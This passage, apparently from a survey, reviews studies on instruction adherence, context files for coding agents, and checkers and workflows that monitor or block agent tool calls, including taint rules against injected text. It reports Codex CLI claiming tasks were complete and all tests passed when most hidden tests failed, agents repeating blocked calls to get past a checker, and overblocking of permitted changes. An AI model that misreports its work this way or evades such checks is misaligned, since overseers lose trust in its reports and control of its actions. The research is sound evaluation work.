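where *p_i(n)* is the probability that the model obeys instruction *i* when *n* − 1 others accompany it. Treating the failures within one prompt as independent does little harm. The serious mistake is to assume that *p* stays the same as the prompt grows.

For a single instruction, *p* can drop drastically. In a test on Python code, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a maximum line length 99% of the time when this was the only style instruction, but 20% when there were five others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 97% to 2%. Reasoning models did better than comparable models without reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, went through the instructions one by one in its chain of thought before answering.

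In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) tested more recent models with far more rules. Each model wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules, giving 160 responses at each number of rules. Five rules were always the same: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, a first word, a closing sentence, and no exclamation marks. The others required or forbade particular words. A program checked every rule. The table gives the share of responses that obeyed every rule.

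| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 120 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

With 80 rules, only four of the 800 responses were perfect. The simple formula predicts a much smaller fall. Sonnet 5's score with ten rules implies a *p* of about 0.994, and at that rate 60% of its responses would still be perfect with 80 rules. The added word rules were also easier, on average, than the five fixed ones, which makes the fall more striking. One possible reason is that the rules interfered with each other, since a short essay has limited room for required words.

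Eliav also varied how the rules were presented, giving each list as markdown, plain text, prose or a table, in either the system prompt or the user's message. No format or placement prevented the collapse at 80 rules. With 160 rules, moving the list from the system prompt to the user's message raised adherence by 6.6 points for Haiku, lowered it by 8.7 for Gemini and made no clear difference for Sonnet. No format was consistently best, though Gemini did much worse with prose and tables from 40 rules upwards, often returning no essay. Developers therefore need to retest these choices when they switch models.

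These figures overstate the problem for most agents, because every rule in Eliav's test applied to every essay. If the shop's system prompt contains 80 rules, perhaps eight of them concern a given refund. At *p* = 0.95, the agent would obey all eight in 66% of cases. But the other 72 rules still take up space, and the agent has to recognise that they don't apply. Real agent prompts are still hard to follow. AgentIF is a 2025 benchmark built from the instructions of deployed agents, and Kutomanov reports that even the best model fully satisfied fewer than 30% of them.

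### Three shapes of decline and a measure of capacity

Counting only perfect responses treats one missed word out of 160 the same as a hundred. IFScale, a 2025 benchmark, instead measures the share of instructions a model obeys. The model writes a business report that must include between 10 and 500 given words. According to Kutomanov, the scores of 20 models declined in three ways as the number of instructions grew. Two reasoning models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were almost flawless up to a certain number of instructions and then deteriorated quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined at a steady rate. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout lost most of their adherence early. The best models obeyed only 68% of 500 instructions, mostly because they left words out.

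These shapes affect how a developer should test a prompt. If a model declines steadily, adding ten rules lowers performance by roughly the same amount however many rules the prompt already has. If a model has a threshold, performance drops little before that point, so a prompt that works with 100 rules may fail with 130.

Kutomanov wanted a single number for how many instructions a model can handle. Ordinary instructions vary in difficulty and affect each other, so Kutomanov used the simplest instruction available, replacing one word with another in a meaningless text. Each occurrence of a listed word is a separate trial with one correct result. The instruction capacity is the number of these rules a model can handle while making a given share of the replacements correctly.

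In 642,430 trials, GPT-4o mini had a capacity of 37 to 38 rules at 95% correct replacements. This fell to 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. The 95% threshold is lenient, since only 15% of responses would be free of errors if each of 37 rules came up once and failures were independent. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, so its capacity is weak evidence about current models. The method matters more than the number because it could be used to compare models in the same unit, but replacing words in nonsense text is very different from judging whether a kettle is faulty.

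The order of instructions matters less than developers often assume. In IFScale, models neglected late instructions more than early ones, but the difference was largest at 150 to 200 instructions and small when there were few. Elder and colleagues found no consistent effect of position among ten instructions. Wording probably matters more than order. Kutomanov describes a test that presented each task in several close variants and gave credit only if the model passed all of them. GPT-5, the most robust model, scored 18% lower than usual, and others scored up to 62% lower. Part of this drop follows from *p^n* again, since a model is less likely to pass every variant than to pass one.

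### Instructions that compete

Instructions can interfere with the task as well as with each other. In work from 2026 that Kutomanov summarises, models had to satisfy requirements on the form of an answer while solving problems of increasing difficulty. Their adherence fell by between 2% and 21%. The drop was largest for requirements that applied at the end of the answer and very small for prohibitions. In one model, a requirement about form lowered accuracy on school arithmetic problems from 93% to 27%.

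Elder and colleagues at IBM studied how instructions interfere with each other. They attached ten instructions to each of 538 questions and excluded outright contradictions, such as requiring and forbidding the same word. This left what they call soft conflicts, pairs of instructions that are difficult but not impossible to satisfy together, such as writing at least 300 words without repeating any. Llama-3.3-70B followed 88% of its instructions when it had two and 66% when it had ten.

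To measure soft conflict, the researchers gave the model each pair of instructions separately and recorded how often it missed at least one, which is *c_ij*. The conflict score of a prompt with *k* instructions is

$$c_s = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \neq j} c_{ij}$$

The average conflict score rose from 0.24 with two instructions to 2.03 with ten, and prompts with higher scores had lower adherence. The correlation between score and adherence was −0.79 with two instructions and −0.37 with ten. Elder and colleagues conclude that conflict explains part of the decline in adherence. They suggest that the correlation weakens because some conflicts involve three or more instructions, and because more instructions are also harder for models to follow, regardless of conflict.

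The rising score is weaker evidence than it appears. It sums over *k*(*k* − 1) ordered pairs and divides by *k*, so it grows with *k* − 1 even if no pair becomes harder. Dividing the published averages by *k* − 1 gives between 0.22 and 0.24 at every size. A typical pair was therefore no harder in a long prompt, but each instruction had more others to conflict with. The score also includes failures on instructions that are hard by themselves. If a model followed each of two unrelated instructions 88% of the time, it would miss at least one in about 23% of responses, close to the 0.24 that Elder and colleagues measured. Conflict probably contributes to the decline, but this score can't separate its effect from the difficulty of the individual instructions.

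McMillan gave a coding agent two contradictory instructions and found no effect on how often it followed the first. The first, in one file, was to begin every function with a particular comment. The second, in another file, was never to put such comments inside functions. The agent added the comment to 64.1% of functions with the contradiction and 63.7% without it. It may have treated the specific instruction as an exception to the general one. If so, a contradiction between two equally specific rules could do more harm.

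Revising a draft recovers some of the lost adherence. When Llama-3.3-70B wrote five revisions of each response and a judge model chose the best, adherence when given ten instructions rose from 66% to 70%. It reached 75% when a program chose instead. The judge model was right only 73% of the time, so much of the potential gain depended on more accurate checking.

### Do context files help coding agents?

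More than 60,000 public code repositories contain a context file with instructions for coding agents, and several agents have a command that writes the file automatically. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) measured whether these files help agents fix bugs and add features. They used 300 tasks from popular Python projects without context files, and built a benchmark of 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written one. The developers' files averaged 641 words. Four combinations of agent and model attempted each task with no file, with a file the agent had generated and, where one existed, with the developers' file. An attempt succeeded if it passed hidden tests.

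Compared with having no file, generated files lowered success by 0.5% on the popular projects and 2% on the others, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. McMillan cites the study as evidence that context files tend to reduce success, which is a stronger claim than these results support. The effect on cost was clearer. Generated files raised it by 20% and 23% on the two sets of tasks, and the developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

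In the recorded runs, the agents did follow the files. They used `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests, and searched and read more of the project, which explains much of the added cost. GPT-5.2 used 14% to 22% more reasoning tokens. But the project overviews common in these files didn't help agents reach the relevant code in fewer steps. GPT-5.1 mini even used steps to search for the context file and reread it, although the text was already in its context.

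In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted 17, three times under each condition. Claude passed 53.3% of runs without a context file and 55.6% with one. Codex passed 58.8% without one and 56.9% with one. A third condition, in which the agent could look up guidance in separate files, didn't help either.

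Khatri then examined runs that had failed by only a few tests. In one, the agent had to refresh a login token before it expired, but instead retried after the failure. In another, the agent built the right optimisation but introduced a bug. The agents lacked skill that no fact in the context file would have supplied. Rerunning two near misses with and without the file never turned a consistent failure into a success.

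Khatri's study is too small to rule out a useful benefit. According to its own simulation, it had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point improvement. Gloaguen and colleagues used many more tasks but ran each only once per condition. Both studies are compatible with a gain of a few points from a well-written file.

### Whether agents obey the file

Many instructions in a context file concern conventions that no test checks, so they are better evaluated by how often the agent follows them. McMillan measured this with a deliberately trivial instruction, telling Claude Code to begin every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. Without the instruction, the comment appeared in none of 524 functions. With it, in the reference set-up, Sonnet 4.6 added the comment to 67.7% of functions, missing about a third even though the instruction was hard to misunderstand.

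Across 1,650 sessions, McMillan varied features of the file that developers worry about:

| Feature | Adherence |
|---|---|
| Length of 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Instruction at the top, centre or bottom | 67.7%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| One file, two files, or two plus files for subfolders | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |

None of these differences was statistically detectable. For length, the data favoured no effect by about ten to one. For position and the number of files, the experiment could not exclude differences of up to about 6 points. The coding task mattered much more, with adherence at 84.4% when the agent built a button and 45.1% when it reworked an existing sidebar. Adherence also tended to fall as a session went on.

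McMillan and Eliav enlarged the prompt in different ways, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. McMillan surrounded one measured instruction with ordinary project notes, while Eliav added rules that the same response had to satisfy. Lengthening a context file probably does less harm when the extra lines are background than when they are further requirements for the same task.

Huang and colleagues tested rules in larger numbers. Each of their 60 coding tasks came with 25 to 35 rules, of which 10 to 27 could be scored. They also ran tasks with a rule removed to see what agents do by default, because an agent that would have run the tests anyway otherwise gets credit for obeying an instruction to run them. Twelve models obeyed between 72.1% and 85.9% of the scored rules. Every model did worse on rules that opposed the default behaviour, by 3.6 to 7.4 points. The instructions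 a developer most needs to write are usually of this kind, because the agent already follows the others by default.

Even at 85.9% per rule, the best model would obey ten independent rules together only 22% of the time. These percentages are approximate because a judge model contributed to 87% of the verdicts, and in an earlier audit it agreed with people only 69% of the time. Such judges can be misleading: with ten instructions, the judge model used by Harada and colleagues passed 66% of responses, while code that checked the same instructions passed 21%. In the part of Huang's benchmark that programs alone could score, the gap for rules that go against the default was larger, at 13 points.

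### Why the studies disagree

Voria and colleagues report that Lulla and colleagues found AGENTS.md files were associated with a 28.6% shorter running time and 16.6% fewer tokens. This seems hard to reconcile with Gloaguen and colleagues' finding that costs rose by 20%. Khatri suggests that the studies may have used tasks on which different agents were able to improve. Of the 15 tasks that both of Khatri's agents attempted, six were borderline for one agent but not the other. But the choice of agent can't fully explain the disagreement over cost, because Lulla and colleagues studied Codex, and Gloaguen and colleagues saw costs rise with Codex too.

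The file's content is a better explanation. An instruction to run the whole test suite adds work, but a warning that the suite is slow can reduce it. In one of Khatri's three projects, the file included a warning that the full suite takes more than 20 minutes. With that file in its context, Claude ran the full suite 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7, and the average time fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. The result comes from five tasks and is not statistically significant, but Claude's behaviour changed as one would expect from the warning. On another project, whose tests were fast, Claude took slightly longer with the file.

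A file can improve success only if it contains information the agent needs and couldn't easily find. A file that the agent generates from the repository is unlikely to, because the agent can read the same code when it starts work and may already know a popular Python project from training. Developers can add facts that are missing from the code, which may be why their files did better than generated ones. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting files to such facts, for example unusual conventions, and leaving out what the README already covers.

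The choice of model also affects the result, and larger models don't always do better. With the same file, Opus 4.6 added McMillan's comment to 54.9% of functions, compared with 67.7% for the smaller Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.7 reached 82.0%, but it ran in a newer version of Claude Code with extended reasoning, so the improvement may not be due to the model alone. Opus 4.7 also replied to some tasks with a question instead of code.

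Evidence from everyday development is harder to interpret. Voria and colleagues checked instructions from real context files against 6,541 changes that agents made in 268 projects. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but the results split sharply between instructions they followed consistently and ones they never followed. Part of this split comes from sparse data. About a quarter of the instructions applied to only one change, so they could only score 0% or 100%. Many others left no evidence in the finished code. For example, "Run the linter" is a clear instruction, but checking whether the agent followed it requires monitoring the agent's commands.

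## Rules enforced outside the model

A program that monitors an agent's commands can also stop them. The model proposes a tool call in the usual way, but the harness hands the call to a checker before running it. One round goes like this:

1. The model proposes a call, for example `refund(order 4417, 39.90)`.
2. The harness holds the call. It may let through calls that only look something up, because these change nothing.
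3. The checker reads the call together with any other information it has, such as the order database or the conversation.
4. The checker allows the call, blocks it, or returns it with a reason for the model to read.

A small script can be enough to intercept an agent's calls. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a system that puts a script named `npm` in a folder that the computer searches before it reaches the real `npm`, a tool for managing JavaScript packages. When the agent runs an `npm` command, the script checks it against the project's rules, then either starts the real program or prints the rule that the command broke. The system is designed to catch mistakes by well-intentioned agents, not to protect against attackers.

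The checker may be ordinary code or a second model. Developers can also limit what the agent can do, either by using a workflow that offers only the currently permitted steps or by redesigning its tools to remove the unwanted action. These approaches fail in different ways, mostly because different information is available to each.

### The refund check in code

The shop's check on identity and the 30-day limit can take further conditions, such as a cap on the amount:

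```
before refund(order, amount) runs:
    apply the identity and 30-day checks as before
    if amount > order.amount_paid:
        block, and return "The refund exceeds the price paid."
    otherwise carry out the refund
```

Every condition refers to something in the shop's records, so the code applies it the same way on every call. If the policy also tells the agent to state the amount and get the customer's agreement before it pays, the code can't check this from the call, which looks the same whether or not the customer agreed. The developer could make the code search the conversation for "yes", but this would miss "go ahead" and accept "yes, I've tried another socket". The code also can't enforce an instruction to be patient with customers who have had trouble, because tone isn't part of a tool call.

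Such requirements are common. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, went through the airline policy of τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark, and found that 29 of its 43 requirements depend on the dialogue or on earlier tool results. They also derived what a checker loses by ignoring this history. Let *A* be the proposed call, *H* the history before it, and *Y* equal 1 if the call complies with the policy and 0 if it doesn't. Let *p* be the probability of compliance given both *H* and *A*. If the checker reads only *A* and outputs a score *g(A)*, its lowest possible mean squared error is

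$$\min_g\ \mathbb{E}\big[(Y-g(A))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(p \mid A)\big]$$

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even with the full history. The second is the uncertainty added by not reading it. If customers had agreed to the refund in 80% of the conversations that end in a given refund call, and the history always shows whether they agreed, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Without the history, the checker must either block all of these refunds or allow all of them, including the 20% that customers hadn't agreed to. More elaborate code can't help unless it also reads the history.

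### Rules about what led to an action

The part of the history that consists of tool calls and results is easier to put into rules than the dialogue. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built FORGE, which enforces rules written in Datalog, a logic language developed for querying databases. FORGE records each message, tool call and result as an event and links it to the earlier events that may have influenced it. One of the paper's rules is

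```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

This blocks any action *a* that sends something outside the organisation, if untrusted text influenced it and it carries sensitive data. Two further rules define the word "tainted": an event is tainted if it is untrusted input, or if it depends on a tainted event. The label therefore passes along a chain of any length, for instance from a supplier's document to the agent's summary and on to an email. A check on the email call alone couldn't tell this case from a harmless one. The shop's identity rule would be shorter: `Deny(a) :- Refund(a), not Verified(a).`

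A denial overrides any permission, and a default applies when the rules yield neither. Datalog always reaches a single answer on a finite set of facts, so the checker will neither hang nor contradict itself. Palumbo and colleagues prove guarantees on this basis, assuming that the written policy matches what its owner wants, the recorded facts are accurate, and every relevant action passes through the monitor. They report that on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks hidden in the text an agent reads, FORGE was about as secure as information-flow control, an established defence, while the agents completed substantially more tasks.

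Rules that depend on what people said are still hard to check. Kang and colleagues point out that the published airline policy for PCAS, an earlier system from the same group, searches messages for listed keywords, so it fails when a customer uses different words. FORGE also lets a policy call a classifier, which handles paraphrase better but makes the check depend on a model's judgement again.

### A second model as the checker

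Kang and colleagues' PolicyGuard uses such judgement throughout. When the agent proposes a call that would change the database, a second model receives the call, the conversation, the policy and a checklist that an LLM has generated for that tool from the policy. It marks each requirement as met or not met. If it blocks the call, it writes one to three sentences telling the agent what to do next, such as offering insurance. The harness deletes the blocked call from the history, which may itself help, since Gumaan found that small models tend to repeat a failed call that is still in their context.

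The main test used 50 airline tasks with four trials each. The checker and the agent always used the same model, so any improvement couldn't come from using a stronger model as the checker. Kang and colleagues also tested ToolGuard, a set of code checks that are generated from the same policy and don't read the conversation. The table gives pass^4.

| Agent | No checker | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
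|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

PolicyGuard's gains of 12, 6 and 12 points correspond to six, three and six tasks. The pooled gain is statistically significant, though some of the gains for individual models are not. Nearly all of it comes from the 24 tasks in which the agent should refuse. With the checker stopping wrong actions, every agent handled all 24 correctly, up from 18, 23 and 18. The checker did little to help the agents complete the 26 tasks that require a change to a booking, where their scores went from 5, 13 and 6 to 5, 15 and 6.

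ToolGuard can prevent agents from making legitimate changes. With it, Sonnet reliably completed only 5 of the 26 permitted changes, down from 13. It blocked 71% to 79% of the calls that would have changed the database, compared with 37% to 58% for PolicyGuard. ToolGuard also returns a fixed error message, which often led agents to retry blindly.

The dialogue accounts for much of the difference. In tests of a simpler PolicyGuard without the checklist, 26% of the runs that required a change succeeded when the input included the dialogue. Without it, none of the 104 such runs succeeded, although the agent still refused correctly in 99% of runs. The checker couldn't confirm that the customer had agreed, so it refused nearly everyone.

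Using a separate checker may also matter. When GPT 5.4 reviewed its own calls with the same policy and checklist, pass^4 rose to 50%, compared with 58% for PolicyGuard. The difference is only four tasks, and a second model can make its own mistakes. When the conversation contained false claims of approval or verified identity, the guarded agent reliably handled 21 to 23 of the 24 refusal tasks, compared with 16 to 18 for the unguarded agent. PolicyGuard checks only calls that change the database, so an agent can still promise a refund in a message.

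### Workflows that control the next step

PolicyGuard helped much less outside the airline domain. With GPT 5.4, it raised pass^4 from 59.6% to 60.5% on retail tasks and from 19.3% to 20.2% on telecom tasks, a gain of one task in each domain. In telecom, 54% of the policy's requirements prescribe an order of steps, compared with about 4% or 5% in the other two domains. An agent that tells a customer to change a setting before diagnosing the fault breaks the procedure, possibly without proposing any change to the database.

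PolicyGuide, by the same researchers, therefore intervenes earlier. An LLM first turns the policy into a graph of steps, each with a condition for moving on. Before the agent answers a customer's message, a verifier model finds each open request's place in the graph by moving past the steps whose conditions the conversation satisfies and stopping at the first step whose condition is unmet. It then gives the agent instructions for that step. Ordinary code stores each request's position, so the agent doesn't have to keep track of it.

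Pass^4 rose from 46% to 62% in airline, from 59.6% to 61.4% in retail, where the gain isn't statistically significant, and from 19.3% to 61.4% in telecom. Kang and colleagues then removed parts of the system to find out which of them mattered, using 50 airline, 40 retail and 40 telecom tasks:

| Set-up | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guide | 46% | 57.5% | 25% |
| Graph in the agent's own prompt | 48% | 35% | 32.5% |
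| Verifier with the policy text | 52% | 57.5% | 35% |
| Verifier with the graph | 62% | 72.5% | 67.5% |

Even with a graph of the full procedure in its prompt, the agent lost track of which step it was on. Adding the graph didn't increase the share of permitted changes the agent completed in any domain, and in retail that share fell from 56% to 31%.

A run can also skip required steps and still end with the correct database. Two of the researchers wrote down the order of steps that each telecom task requires, then counted the runs that reached the right result and followed that order. Without a guide, 17.5% of 160 runs did both, compared with 13.1% with PolicyGuard and 56.2% with PolicyGuide.

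PolicyGuide removes only the first unauthorised database change after each customer message, so an agent can make the change by repeating the call before the next message. This may be why, with GPT 5.4, it reliably handled only 22 of the 24 airline refusal tasks, while PolicyGuard handled all 24. PolicyGuide's verifier can also transfer customers to a human too early, which caused ten of the 18 failed runs examined in an audit.

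A stricter workflow controls which tools the agent has. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared two agents that followed the same procedures for online shopping, loans and telecom support. The static agent had the whole procedure in its system prompt and access to every tool. The dynamic agent had only the current step and its tools. After each tool call, code evaluated a condition such as `riskLevel == 'acceptable'` and replaced the prompt and tools with those of the next step. A dynamic loan agent can't approve an application before the risk assessment, because the approval tool isn't available yet.

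JourneyBench is Observe.AI's own benchmark of a design it deploys in call centres. A conversation scores 0 if its sequence of tool calls differs from the expected one. Otherwise, its score is the share of parameters that are correct. Over 703 conversations, GPT-4o averaged 0.564 as a static agent and 0.717 as a dynamic one. The smaller GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.437 and 0.649 respectively, so its dynamic version scored higher than the static GPT-4o.

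The workflow made almost no difference for GPT-4o when the customer supplied all the information and every tool worked, with scores of 0.871 and 0.873. When a tool failed, the dynamic agent scored 0.857 and the static one 0.511. When information was missing, they scored 0.530 and 0.309. Static agents often went on to the next step despite the failed tool or missing information. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at stopping. The test also favours the workflow, because the conversations were generated from the same graphs that guide the dynamic agent, so every customer's problem had a path through the procedure.

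### Tools without the unwanted action

The shop could avoid part of its refund check by replacing `refund(order, amount)` with `refund_in_full(order)`. The new function takes the amount from the order, so the agent can't choose a wrong one.

Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on coding agents in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*. Their benchmark has about 7,400 narrowly defined tasks, such as completing one function or deleting one file. It counts eleven kinds of misbehaviour, including changing unrelated code, leaving extra files behind and failing the task. They suspected that overly general tools caused many of the faults, since an agent that rewrites a whole file to change one function can easily alter the rest. They built five narrower tools, including one that can edit only the body of a named function.

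They then compared written rules, narrower tools and a combination called CODE-KIT, in which a separate model picks the rules and tools for each task. All agents used Gemini 2.5 Flash in either the smolagents or the OpenHands harness. The table gives the average rate over all eleven misbehaviours, followed by the share of tasks failed.

| Set-up | smolagents | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged agent | 12.8%, 32.1% | 18.2%, 40.1% |
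| Written rules | 13.0%, 44.0% | 17.0%, 46.9% |
| Narrower tools | 10.5%, 52.6% | 15.8%, 38.8% |
| CODE-KIT | 6.1%, 23.9% | 12.3%, 24.8% |

Do and colleagues conclude that written rules make an agent aware of misbehaviour but don't give it better ways to avoid it. The averages are partly misleading because they include failed tasks. When those are excluded, written rules lowered misbehaviour in smolagents from 10.8% to 9.9%, and narrower tools lowered it to 6.3%. In OpenHands, the tools had little advantage: the rules lowered misbehaviour from 16.0% to 14.1%, and the tools lowered it to 13.5%. The failure rates are rough, since the judge model's judgements matched people's only 72% of the time.

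The result was weaker in OpenHands partly because its general file editor and command line stayed available, so agents could still use them to make unrequested changes, even with CODE-KIT. A narrow tool restricts an agent only if the developer also removes the broad one. Choosing tools for each task seems to matter too, because agents that had all five new tools sometimes picked the wrong one.

### Translating a rules file into checks

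Developers can try to convert an existing file of written rules into checks automatically. ContextCov, the system with the substitute `npm` script, uses LLMs to do this. It rewrites each instruction to make sense by itself, adding context from the headings above it ("Use pytest" under "Backend" applies only to the backend), then generates code to check whether the instruction is followed. Some checks inspect commands, and others examine the finished code or the dependencies between its parts. A judge model checks rules that depend on intent, but it can only issue warnings.

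Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 bug-fixing tasks from 12 Python projects, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The projects had no rules files, so an LLM compiled one for each from its documentation and settings. When the agent had the file in its context but nothing enforced the rules, it produced a patch free of violations in 67.0% of tasks. With ContextCov, which could return the agent's work up to five times, this rose to 88.3%. The number of bugs fixed also rose, from 159 to 172.

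The compliance figures come from the same ContextCov checks that told the agent what to correct. They show that agents fix violations when a program points them out, but not whether the checks capture what the rules mean. A third condition, in which a critic model reviewed the patches, scored 50.3%, or 151 clean patches out of 300. The paper gives the same count for the patches that the critic itself judged clean, so this figure may not come from the executable checks.

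Nearly all of the generated code parsed without errors, but code that runs correctly can still misstate the rule. People who reviewed 384 violations that the checks had flagged in existing code agreed with 83%, so about one flag in six was a false alarm. The review didn't count violations that the checks missed. ContextCov also interprets ambiguous rules strictly. It turns "Use pnpm" into a ban on three other package managers throughout the project, even if whoever wrote the rule meant only one folder. Sharma defends this by arguing that developers notice a wrongly blocked command and can correct the rule, whereas a missed violation stays in the code.

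Somebody also has to keep the checks up to date. If a shop extends its refund period to 45 days but doesn't change the check on the same day, the software will keep refusing refunds that the shop now allows. ContextCov regenerates only the checks whose instructions have changed, and developers can read and edit the code before using it. Workflow graphs need more review. When Balaji and colleagues had an LLM generate ten procedures for JourneyBench, five contact-centre experts unanimously accepted only four.

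### One rules file, four agents and a gate

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) set out to compare a written rules file directly with an enforced gate. Dhuri published the hypotheses and analysis code the day before the main run in October 2026. Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode (with a DeepSeek model) each worked on small web applications for payments, insurance claims, scheduling and access control. Each application had a three-step task and hidden tests. Claude Code completed 20 of the applications, and the others completed 12 or 13. With their built-in permission prompts off, the agents worked with no rules file, a 278-word file of security and coding rules, or a neutral file of about the same length.

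Dhuri expected the rules file to reduce bugs, but no condition had any real bugs of the kinds checked, so the file had none to reduce. Automatic checkers flagged 11 possible bugs without a file, 6 with the rules and 14 with the neutral file. Dhuri read the flagged lines without knowing which condition they came from, and all 31 were false alarms, so the lower count with the rules does not support the hypothesis.

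The rules did harm one agent, Codex CLI, which passed 99.0% of the hidden tests without a file, 100% with the neutral file and 67.7% with the rules. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. Codex CLI's score fell because two rules clashed in a way Dhuri hadn't planned. One required agents to implement exactly what each task asked. The other required callers to supply a unique key with any request they might send twice, such as a payment, so that the server could recognise a repeat. A further line required agents to read ambiguous requirements strictly.

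Codex CLI added the key requirement to functions for which the task didn't specify it. The hidden tests sent no key, so the new code rejected their requests. In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex CLI reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, when fewer than half of the hidden tests had passed. The tests it had written itself did pass. Dhuri considers Codex CLI's reading of the file defensible, but the hidden tests are based on the other reading. Enforcing the key rule would probably have made matters worse by imposing the same requirement on all four agents.

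In the comparison with a gate, three agents faced four kinds of boundary they weren't supposed to cross, with 15 runs per condition for each kind. The gate was a filter that blocked forbidden requests to a simulated service. Agents made such requests in 5 of the 90 runs with the gate (3 of 45 without the rules file and 2 of 45 with it). All five were OpenCode runs, and the gate blocked every forbidden request. With the neutral file and no gate, the same kinds of request reached the service in 7 of 45 runs, and the service itself refused them in 3 of those runs.

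These counts can't show whether the rules file changed behaviour at the boundaries. Dhuri had planned to run the agents with and without the gate, but an error in the script put the gate in front of every run with the rules file and every run without a file at three of the four boundaries. With only 15 runs per condition, the study was also below its own minimum of 20 for a verdict. Dhuri reports further faults:

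- Codex CLI ran a different model from the registered one.
- Gemini CLI ran out of credit, which excluded 83 of its task sequences and kept it out of the boundary tests.
- Dhuri was the only person to score the agents' messages, and did the later passes after seeing which condition each came from.
- Three planned conditions never ran, including one that would have repeated the rules at every step.

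The large drop for Codex CLI comes from six small applications with one run each, so it does not reliably show how often such a clash would occur. Dhuri concludes that the file acted as advice. The Codex CLI result supports this, since four agents read the same text in two different ways. The gate's perfect record is less surprising, because Dhuri had designed the boundaries and could list every forbidden request in advance.

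## Retrieving guidance when it is needed

Retrieval selects which policies, instructions or skills the model reads for the current turn, which can shorten the list. If eight of the shop's 80 rules concern a given refund, the model might read only those eight, provided that something picks the right ones. The model can still misread or ignore the retrieved text, as it can any other instruction or demonstration. Retrieval therefore can't guarantee that a forbidden request is blocked, whereas a gate blocks it whether or not the agent has read the rule.

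### Searching a store of policies

The selection method that takes the least compute is a similarity search that retrieves the few stored policies closest to the conversation. Marcovitz (2026) tested this in *Signals and Queries* with 36 airline policies at 254 points in simulated τ²-bench conversations. Even when the search returned 15 of the 36 policies, it found only about 66% of the relevant ones. The number of policies that apply varies widely from turn to turn, so a search that returns a fixed number retrieves too many for some turns and too few for others.

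Marcovitz, who works on Parlant, a framework for customer-facing agents, replaced the fixed number with a small classifier for each policy. An LLM first writes ten messages that should activate the policy and ten near misses that should not. For a policy on cancelling flights, a near miss might be a request to move a flight from Tuesday to Thursday. The classifier learns to separate the two groups, and at turn *t* it gives policy *j* the score

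$$z_j(t) = \max\Big(w_j \cdot q_{\text{all}},\ \max_{u \le t}\ w_j \cdot q_u\Big) + b_j$$

Here *q_all* is the vector of the whole conversation so far, *q_u* is the vector of the customer's message at turn *u*, and *w_j* and *b_j* are the classifier's learned parameters. The harness adds every policy whose score exceeds a threshold. Because the score uses the best match over all messages so far, a policy stays in the context even after the customer changes the subject. Policies therefore accumulate, and in a long conversation the selection grows towards the full list unless old entries are removed.

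With a low threshold, the classifiers reached 93% recall, but only 32% of the policies they retrieved were relevant. A plain cosine threshold did almost as well, at 93% and 31%. Changing the training data made a larger difference. In a separate test, the relevant share rose from 34% to 44% when the training messages came from other simulated conversations instead of being invented by an LLM. High recall could also mean leaving the agent with most of the policies, since Marcovitz reports only that the filter removes at least 30% of them. An LLM judged which policies were relevant, and its judgements weren't checked against human ones. The experiment measured only the matching, not how an agent used the retrieved policies.

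### Matching guidelines with a separate model call

A language model can judge relevance better than a vector comparison can, but it uses more compute. In this design, the developer writes guidelines that each pair a condition with an action. One of the shop's guidelines might pair "the customer reports a faulty appliance" with "ask what happens when they switch it on".

IBM's *Guidelines*, part of the documentation for its agent platform watsonx Orchestrate, describes the procedure. Whenever a customer's message or a tool result arrives, the platform makes an extra model call with the last 20 messages and the conditions of all guidelines, and the model picks the guidelines that apply. The platform then inserts these into the system prompt, after the agent's ordinary instructions, with wording that gives them priority, before it runs the agent's own call.

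The matching call leaves out the agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and its context variables, which are values that the software stores outside the conversation. "The customer reports a faulty appliance" is therefore a good condition, but "the customer is a premium member" fails if the membership appears only in a variable. A cue in the conversation can also lead to the wrong match. In IBM's example, a user asks for something "ASAP" and the matcher selects the guideline for urgent requests. The agent has the full context, which shows that this is a routine request for documentation, but it also has a high-priority instruction to treat the request as urgent, and no later step resolves the conflict.

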